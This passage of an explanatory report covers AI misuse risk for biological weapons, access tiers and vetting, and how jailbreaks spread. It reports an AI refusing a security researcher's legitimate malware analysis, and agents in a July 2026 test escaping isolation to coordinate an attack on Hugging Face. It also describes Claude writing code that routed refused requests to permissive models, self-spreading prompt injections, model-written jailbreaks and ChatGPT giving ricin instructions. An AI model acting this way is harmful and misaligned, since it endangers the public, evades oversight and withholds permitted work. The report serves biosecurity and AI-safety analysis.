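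These ratings determine which safeguards a company applies, but they don't measure how likely an attack is. "High" and CB-1 both leave room for considerable doubt, and the evidence from novices in laboratories is much weaker than the labels might suggest. Developers also grade their own models and have commercial reasons to want both a reputation for powerful models and permission to sell them.

### What physical controls can still stop

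Physical controls don't depend on a model's refusals, so they still apply after a jailbreak. One of the most important is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequences with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, staff can ask the customer to explain it, refuse to fill it or alert the authorities.

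An attacker with a perfect set of instructions may therefore still fail to get the materials. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan, a 10% chance of obtaining what it requires and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work. The chance of doing all three is:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1%

If a jailbroken model raises the chance of a workable plan to 80%, the overall chance of success rises to 0.4%. If better screening also cuts the chance of obtaining the materials to 1%, the overall chance falls to 0.04%, lower than without the model. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the model helps only with planning. A model that also improved the laboratory work would raise the overall chance further.

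DNA screening protects the public only if the companies that make DNA do it, and a list of known threats may miss a new one. AI could also weaken screening, so Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would get past it. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for stronger screening. But in *Anthropic report*, the physician and public health journalist Gounder (2026) still found gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for dangerous research. Gounder was writing after Anthropic disclosed five cases of risky biology research on Claude.

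Other controls apply at different points. Laboratories that hold dangerous organisms restrict entry and keep records of their stocks. Suppliers can refuse to sell sensitive equipment to buyers they can't identify, and safety committees review risky experiments. If all of these fail, disease surveillance and medical treatment can still limit an outbreak.

These measures work best against a novice, who has no laboratory, no history as a customer and no obvious reason to order unusual materials. A trained biologist may pass identity checks easily, so it matters more that companies examine the order itself and that colleagues notice unexplained work. A state can avoid commercial screening entirely by producing materials in its own facilities.

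## Has anyone tried to use AI models this way?

People have asked AI models for help with poisons and pathogens, and working scientists have used them for research that could support a biological weapon. However, no AI company has publicly linked its models to a finished biological weapon. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report and a Wall Street Journal investigation of OpenAI from July. In several cases, the models answered without a jailbreak.

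### Five research projects on Claude

Anthropic's report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and its biology chapter describes five projects. In each case, the company suspected that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, had deliberately hidden who and where they were, or both, according to an NBC News story that Common Dreams quotes. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant any harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

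In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. They wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade immunity. Anthropic was particularly concerned because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

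The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Many of them were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform hid its customers' locations. Its developer had also built its own version of fallback, which sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days. The developer then had Claude write much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, describing the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit material from the chikungunya research, so Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the original application, but it hadn't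 stopped the project or all of Claude's help with it. Anthropic doesn't name the Claude models involved. Gounder points out that it also doesn't identify the competitor's model or say whether that model answered.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu experiments. The project concerned how the virus adapts to mammals and why it causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Such research could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early if one arises naturally, but it could also help someone create one. The researcher seemed to work at a credible institution, but had hidden their location and used an email address with an automatically generated name. Labels on the data suggested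 that the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and, later, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help, although it counts study design and data analysis as clerical. The plans were at a very early stage.

A stronger model did much more in the third case. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. It supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The application described a state-linked laboratory with facilities for dangerous live viruses. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work, whose stated aim was to understand how a virus could be weakened. The same knowledge could help someone preserve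 or strengthen a virus's ability to escape the immune system. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, which makes it harder to identify who was asking.

The last two projects involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to catalogue animal venom components and write software that generated optimised versions of them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also included components that could cause paralysis, some of them from export-controlled toxins.

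The other researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins for a national research programme, again with largely medical aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher also wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the bacterial toxin and the viral protein vague.

Anthropic doesn't name the models in either toxin case. Its classifier barely interfered, because the company had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from designing new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts in May for breaking its rules on supported regions.

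The company's classifiers stopped only the chikungunya application and pushed the bird flu project onto weaker models. In the other three cases, the users got substantial help before they lost their accounts. Several headlines credited the company with blocking the research, which fairly describes the account bans but overstates what the classifiers did.

Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse in the threat report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. Stricter safeguards may explain this, but outsiders also had fewer chances to misuse Fable 5, which was on sale for less than three months of the period the report covered, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic sold only to vetted partners.

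### A hidden purpose instead of a jailbreak

In this pattern, users hide a project's purpose and divide the work among many sessions so that each request looks like ordinary science. The danger lies in the project as a whole, and the safeguards allow the individual requests, so users don't have to defeat them as they would in a classic jailbreak. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* makes a similar distinction, saying that the researchers "didn't exactly 'hack' Claude".

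Anthropic has good evidence that users hid their locations and some evidence that they hid their purposes. It has not shown that any of them split up a project specifically to fool a classifier, and a long research project naturally takes many conversations.

Even monitoring an account's whole history may not reveal a project's purpose, because the user may not know it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

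### Users who asked ChatGPT about poisons

Some users are much more open about what they want. Kim (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that early in 2026 someone asked ChatGPT how to make the poison ricin, saying it was for killing their parents, and that ChatGPT gave detailed instructions.

In July, The Wall Street Journal investigated conversations in which hundreds of people around the world, starting in the summer of 2025, had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Other users asked about pathogens, including a vaccine-resistant form of measles (CybersecAsia, 2026, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*). OpenAI employees thought a high-school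 biology student could have followed some answers. Biology and terrorism experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some answers "deadly accurate".

These findings are serious but hard to assess. The Journal relied partly on unnamed current and former employees of AI companies, and outsiders can't read the conversations. The figure of "hundreds" includes everyone who asked, whether or not they got a usable answer. It also combines pathogens with poisons such as ricin, which can kill people but can't start an epidemic. Even an accurate written answer doesn't give a beginner the skill to use it, as the laboratory trial with novices showed. Some users may have been curious or testing the model, although Pearl thinks the Journal strongly implied that the conversations weren't safety exercises.

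OpenAI banned the users but didn't report them to the authorities, and US law didn't require it to. The company told the Journal it contacts law enforcement when it considers a threat credible and real. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. If OpenAI saw the ricin conversation at the time, it isn't clear why an explicit plan to kill two people didn't meet its standard for reporting.

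For some of the users in the Journal's findings, OpenAI's policy on what to answer may have mattered more than how well its safeguards resisted attack. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release of GPT-5, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, because they didn't want to obstruct health researchers. That fits SecureBio's finding that GPT-5 models answered many dangerous biology questions without a jailbreak.

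Some evidence also suggests that violent groups use jailbreaks. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot and jailbreaking them when necessary, though that doesn't mean they were working on biological weapons. Pearl describes a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for an attack, but adds that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them too.

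### Do the Claude cases point to weapons programmes?

Two former US officials who read Anthropic's report before its release found it alarming. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, and argued that only trusted researchers should have access to such abilities. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

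Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, warned Gounder against concluding from these cases that any country was secretly developing weapons. The pathogens already threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on diseases that could affect its troops. Koblentz would judge a project by the researcher's publications, the institution's ties, the funding and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Outsiders can't make those checks because Anthropic withheld the names, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing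 wrong.

Another biosecurity expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases could involve legitimate scientists getting around a regional block to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues. This objection is strong because any scientist in a blocked country has to get around the restriction to use Claude, whatever they are working on. A hidden location is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent.

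Attempts to avoid refusals are ambiguous too. Claude models refuse many harmless questions related to dangerous subjects, so ordinary virologists have a reason to want a more permissive model. The vague progress reports are harder to explain as a response to Anthropic's rules, although a researcher might have kept them vague to protect unpublished results.

The sceptics' reading of the published facts is at least as plausible as Weber's. The bans could still be reasonable, because Anthropic had to act without knowing the researchers' aims, and missing a real weapons project would do far more harm than inconveniencing a scientist.

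Some critics were more concerned that the decision was left to Anthropic. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching the attempts and publishing them, but noted that it had done both voluntarily. No US policy required developers to assess their leading models for biological risks. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made a similar complaint and called on Congress to ban the use of AI to create biological or nuclear weapons, Common Dreams reports.

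*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, questioned over 100 specialists in national security. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts saw the main threat as AI making the work easier for less skilled people and states. The five Claude cases provide little evidence about that threat, since the users were trained scientists. The ChatGPT users may be closer to the people the experts had in mind, but most asked about poisons, while the experts were mainly concerned about pandemics.

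### What companies can't see

Threat reports can't show how common this kind of misuse is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were unusual. In an Associated Press story, the company calls them "the most notable and novel threat activity we've identified to date".

In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, but the company didn't give a number for either group. It also didn't run the same search on universities in countries it considers friendly, so there is no baseline for how much dual-use work to expect from biologists in general.

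Companies may also choose not to disclose cases. Anthropic wrote in September that it knew of no private company that had publicly shared evidence of potential biological weapons misuse on its own platform. OpenAI had already banned users for asking about such weapons, but the public learned of the bans from a newspaper. Anthropic also has an interest in how its own cases look, because they support its argument that only vetted users should get the strongest biological abilities.

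Each company sees only its own part of a project. When the chikungunya platform sent a request to a competitor, Anthropic could no longer follow it. The platform also used a service that didn't retain its conversations, which left investigators less to read.

Developers normally can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Someone with a serious reason for secrecy can use one, so the most worrying projects may never appear in a threat report. For now, that person would usually have to accept a weaker model. Pearl suggests that uncensored versions of 2026's leading models could be about two years away, but SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only four months behind, which implies a much shorter wait.

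## Who gets fewer restrictions: consumers, businesses or vetted users?

Vetted users get the fewest restrictions. Other paying customers, including large companies, get the same safeguards against weapons help as someone using a consumer app. A business contract can change how long the developer keeps the customer's data and who may read it, but not which weapons questions the model answers.

An access tier is a class of users who get a model under the same restrictions, data rules and checks. Most people use a consumer app. Programmers connect their own software to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Organisations can buy an enterprise plan for their staff or use a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Trusted access is a tier with looser safeguards for people or organisations the developer has vetted.

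For Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, the tiers compare as follows:

| Route | Safeguards | Who gets in | Data kept | Who can see misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Full | Anyone who can open an account | Conversations, as standard | Anthropic |
| API | Full | Anyone with a developer account | 30 days or more by default | Anthropic |
| Enterprise plan | Full | Staff the company admits | 30 days or more by default, with some temporary exemptions | Anthropic and, under a new system, the company |
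| Cloud provider | Full | The provider's customers | Same as enterprise, sometimes on the provider's computers | Anthropic's automated systems, with human review on some platforms |
| Trusted access | Looser in one field | Applicants who pass identity and professional checks | 30 days or more by default, with some exemptions | Anthropic and the user's organisation |

### What an enterprise plan buys

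Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* advertises central control of staff accounts and compliance with a company's rules on access, audits and data retention. It does not advertise the removal of safeguards against weapons help, though some people believe that an enterprise plan removes them.

The belief that businesses face fewer restrictions may come from zero-retention contracts, under which a developer agrees not to store a customer's requests and answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on its most capable models, explains that this exemption affects only the retention and review of stored data. The usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic", so a virologist at a drug company is subject to the same biology classifier as a student with a personal account.

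Customers who buy through a cloud provider also face the safeguards, because Anthropic applies the same policies on every platform that offers the model. Proving that they are scientists doesn't exempt researchers either. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to research groups whose leaders it had verified, but it still limited biologists and chemists in those groups to its less capable Opus models for professional work.

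Enterprise customers have been able to use Mythos indirectly since August through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. They receive the scan results but can't ask the model arbitrary questions. A company quoted by SecurityWeek said this arrangement gave defenders the model's abilities without making it accessible to people who might misuse it.

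### One model under two names

Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which is for vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic has released three such pairs: version 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November.

Mythos and Fable get similar test scores outside the restricted subjects. On a set of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap was wider on a coding test in September, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

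A Mythos account approved for biology gives its user much of what a jailbreak of Fable would, so the checks on who gets such an account matter as much as the classifiers do.

Anthropic has widened access in stages. It first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it ran with the US government. Version 5.1 went only to US organisations at first. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for version 5.2 through separate programmes.

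### Who qualifies for looser cyber safeguards

The Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals do work that Anthropic's classifiers would otherwise block. Ordinary tasks such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws don't require it. Since October 2026 the programme has had three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail:

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
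|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing code that exploits flaws | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration details and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one piece of independent evidence, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client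 reference. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also stay on at every level, so a tester with permission to attack a power grid's computers still can't get help from Mythos with restricted virology.

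Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use Claude for clients, who may receive the finished work but may not query the model themselves. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a vetted company's customers do so. This matters because resellers can conceal who is making the requests, as in some of the research projects Anthropic disclosed in September.

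OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted security teams a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May, about a month after its chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Individuals can also join OpenAI's programme. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in it and then applying to Anthropic's.

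Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict their models' strongest cyber abilities in much the same way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that this gives them a say in which defenders can use the best tools, whereas defenders' advantage used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure.

### Who qualifies for looser biology safeguards

Anthropic's counterpart for biology is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government for life-science professionals whose work the ordinary restrictions affect. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, participants can use Mythos for professional research and development that Fable would redirect to an Opus model, and all other safeguards remain in place. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) noted that the program was still invitation-only in early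 September. By November, researchers could apply.

OpenAI offers several routes:

- **Its ordinary models with looser safeguards.** Organisations apply for a Trusted Access tier by proving their identity, their affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists approved uses ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching, and even research by investors assessing biotechnology companies.
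- **A specialised model.** GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI calls its most capable model for life-sciences research, is open only to eligible institutions. When it launched in April, OpenAI said it would reserve access for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).
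- **Biodefence.** OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for vetted developers and government partners who are building tools against biological threats.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also describes special access for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Its models may then give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI says the models still block answers associated with weaponisation and that monitoring continues.

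The companies differ most in how they package access. Anthropic's vetted users get the same model as the public but with different safeguards, while OpenAI offers both that arrangement and a separate biology model. OpenAI's contract also requires customers to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims that result if somebody misuses their access in breach of the terms. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this.

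### Why Anthropic began keeping business data

The 30-day storage rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 covered every Fable and Mythos model on every platform, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Stored conversations help Anthropic detect repeated attempts and projects split into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping one will work. Stored copies make the repetition obvious, but a developer that discards each version immediately would see only unrelated requests.

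The 30-day retention period is a compromise. An attacker who asked one question every five weeks would never have two stored at once, unless Anthropic kept the earlier one longer because an automated system had flagged it. But a project carried out this way would be extremely slow, and the attacks Anthropic describes involve far more traffic.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each viewing. Anthropic also says it has never trained models on business customers' data without permission.

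Many customers still objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* complains that the rule overrode agreements companies had already negotiated, and that Anthropic alone set the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards, without real public governance. Mentat's article on the rule, *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), reports that the day after launch, Microsoft told its own employees not to use Fable 5 for work, although it sells the model through its cloud.

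Companies could avoid the rule by staying with older Claude models, which kept their existing terms, but they would then have to do without the best model. Some also had legal or contractual reasons to object. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold information that only certain people may legally see, and adding another company that stores such data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts.

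### Keeping the data in the customer's own cloud

In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. The stored conversations stay in a cloud account that the customer controls, and the customer can choose to encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological capabilities or the use of stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate.

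Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says this combines the privacy of zero retention with monitoring over time. Each part is optional. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

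Thirty-day data retention remains Anthropic's default, so CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic planned to phase in the new system from the autumn. In the meantime, it has let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work, and some security teams with existing exemptions may do the same with Mythos 5.2.

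Under this temporary arrangement, Anthropic relies on real-time classifiers for exempt customers, without the stored record. The exempt companies are probably unlikely to build weapons, but the missing record would make it harder to detect someone who stole one of their accounts.

The permanent system should work well when the customer is a victim of misuse. A bank wants to know if an outsider is using its account, and it knows better than Anthropic what its staff should be doing. The system is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, since the warning may go to the people behind it. Connecting activity across several companies could also be harder if each keeps its own records, although Anthropic says the monitoring will still cover activity across accounts.

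### How access tiers fail

The simplest failure is a stolen API key, the string of characters that identifies a paying account. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the owner's name. One stolen key remained in use for about three weeks. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that the theft is hard to spot without watching for unusual traffic.

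A thief who steals an ordinary business's API key can use it under that business's identity and at its expense, and can move on to another account if Anthropic bans that one, but the safeguards stay the same. A key stolen from a vetted team is worse because its requests also get the looser safeguards.

Anthropic has therefore made vetted teams replace their keys at least every seven days. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the week, a stolen key works for three and a half days on average. But a thief who still has access to the computer where the team stores its keys can copy the new one. Anthropic is now phasing out such keys. Its developer console already requires the two higher cyber levels to switch them off. On December 15, 2026, the same rule will apply to Defense Access, which will also start requiring login checks designed to resist fake sign-in pages, as the higher levels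 already do.

False identities are a bigger problem in the open tiers, where accounts are cheap. Anthropic says people who copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. The operator of the chikungunya platform got around a ban and Anthropic's regional restrictions. Blocking a country's internet addresses does little if a company elsewhere passes on requests from that country.

Photo IDs, selfies and business records make it much harder to get trusted access under false pretences, but they are less of an obstacle to a patient group that sets up a genuine business. A firm with real hacking skill could earn a public credit for finding a flaw. That would be enough independent evidence for Red Team Access, though it wouldn't guarantee approval. Applicants also vouch for some of their own security. Anthropic asks higher-level organisations to attest that they run background checks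 and control their staff's devices, and OpenAI has biology customers tick boxes describing their precautions. A false statement breaks the contract, which gives the company grounds to end access but doesn't prevent the first misuse.

Insiders are the hardest to stop, because they have already passed the checks and have a plausible reason to ask about dangerous subjects. OpenAI's biology terms mention channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. Anthropic limits its two higher cyber levels to named teams. These rules reduce the number of people who could misuse their access and give colleagues a reason to watch for misuse, but a careful employee could still make harmful work look like an approved project.

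### Does vetting shut out legitimate scientists?

Vetting shuts out some legitimate scientists. Fable 5's launch met a backlash from AI researchers over its fallback for questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. IntuitionLabs warned that if a classifier switches models partway through an analysis, other scientists may not be able to reproduce the result, so researchers should record each switch.

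Security researchers have had similar trouble. One, who writes the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help analyse malware that searched for Claude Code's own files. Claude Code refused and linked to the verification application form.

Vetting is harder for some applicants than for others. A university or drug company can produce registration papers, security policies and a person responsible for insider threats, but a small laboratory may have none of these. Scientists outside the US waited longer for Mythos, and in June a government order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. People in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude can't openly apply.

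As with classifier flags, most of the people turned away will be honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply for biology access and 10 of them intend harm. If the checks reject 90% of the harmful applicants and 10% of the honest ones, they turn away nine harmful applicants and 999 honest ones, and one harmful applicant still gets access.

Defenders of vetting can reply that those 999 can still use an Opus model, which some tests suggest is nearly as good. When asked to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. However, Anthropic ran Opus without its safeguards in that test, so a scientist without special access might get less help. The gap was also much wider on the general scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%.

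A better reply is that wrongly rejecting a scientist does far less harm than approving the wrong person. The scientist works more slowly and can apply again, while the wrong person could use Mythos to get months of expert help towards a weapon. Biologists already accept identity checks and restricted entry in laboratories that hold dangerous organisms. Without vetting, everyone may face stricter safeguards, since developers are unlikely to offer their strongest biology help to anonymous users.

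This justifies checking people before giving them Mythos, but not every feature of the current checks. Nationality and the size of an institution's compliance department are weak evidence of what a scientist intends. Anthropic told users in September that it was working with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners. Until it does, a virologist at a small institute abroad may have to choose between a weaker Claude model and an open-weight model that no developer monitors.

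## Can one jailbroken model compromise others?

One jailbroken model can help compromise others, but a jailbreak affects only one session. For it to spread, a person or program has to send the harmful text to another system, and the text has to work there too.

Jailbreaks and harmful behavior can spread between AI systems in five ways. People can reuse one technique on many models. A model can write attacks on other models. An agent can pass harmful instructions to agents that read its output. Those instructions can persist in shared memory or files. A model can also copy itself, or another model, to new machines. Researchers have demonstrated all five in tests. Outside tests, people share jailbreaks openly, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents joined an attack that a few of them had begun. But nobody had jailbroken those agents, and the 2026 studies of self-spreading prompts took place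 in simulations or controlled tests.

### One technique on many models

The simplest way for a jailbreak to spread is for people to copy it and try it on other models. It has to get past each new model's safeguards, and it may succeed because different developers' refusal training can leave similar gaps.

A jailbreak is most likely to carry over from one model to another when little has changed between them. For example, the public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Results vary much more between companies. The FAR.AI toolkit that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

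In this case, people copy the jailbreak from one model to another, and the first model plays no part in compromising the second. Publishing a jailbreak also lets developers see the technique and block it, except on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Models that write attacks on other models

A model can also jailbreak another model in place of a human. This requires an attacking model that can write the attack and doesn't refuse to, a way for it to send messages to the target, and a target that complies. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) found that reasoning models can jailbreak other models unaided.

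Their success depended heavily on the target model. DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the highest harm score to 90% of the 70 harmful requests, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 2.86%. The study's overall success rate of 97.14% is less informative, because it counts a request as a success if any attacking model got such an answer from any target. All the models in the study are now out of date.

The attackers were ordinary models that nobody had jailbroken or retrained, so this channel doesn't require a jailbroken model. Jailbreaking an attacker would matter mainly if its developer had trained it to refuse to attack other models. The targets gave harmful answers, but the study didn't test whether they would then attack other models.

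Developers use the same ability for defence. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI trained a model to find prompt injections that could mislead its browser agent, so that the company could find weaknesses before outsiders did.

### Instructions that pass between agents

When agents read one another's output, a harmful instruction can spread if the receiving agent acts on it and passes it on. This kind of spread is a form of prompt injection. If the agent acts on the instruction but doesn't repeat it, the spread stops there.

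*Prompt Infection* (2024) showed that self-copying prompts could pass from one model to another. In a simulated society of agents, however, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero unless the attack also interfered with the agents' memory.

Newer agents have more tools and run for longer, which gives an instruction more chances to spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a controlled test of a widely used agent framework with five language models. A single message was enough to start an infection that spread from agent to agent without further help from the attacker. The controls that could have stopped the spread were off in every public configuration of the framework the researchers examined.

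While OpenAI was training its models to resist attacks, injections emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. The company reported this in September, according to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of assistants whose users share files. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools.

Attempts on real agents have also begun. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a report that found 506 prompt injections there. That figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

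An attacker could also have reached Moltbook's agents more directly. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that the agents' setup instructions had them fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. Anyone who gained control of that file could have sent instructions to a huge number of agents without needing them to infect one another.

### How readily agents continue harmful work

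An agent that would refuse a harmful request may still continue harmful work that another agent has started. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested this by building 20 scenarios, including software releases, medical communication and finance, in which an agent could take either a safe action or a prohibited one.

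In the main comparison, agents given an ordinary task took the prohibited action in 0% to 5% of scenarios. Agents that inherited a work history ending just before the prohibited action took it in 40% to 95%. These higher rates were 5 to 45 percentage points above those seen when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result.

That is a large effect, but the test was small. Each scenario was run only once per condition, so 5% represents a single scenario. Wu and colleagues also presented the history as the agent's own previous work, and a message from an unfamiliar agent might have less influence. They measured only one handover at a time and don't claim to have shown a self-sustaining outbreak.

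### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a harmful plan spread among real agents. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

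These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of those agents quickly joined the attack.

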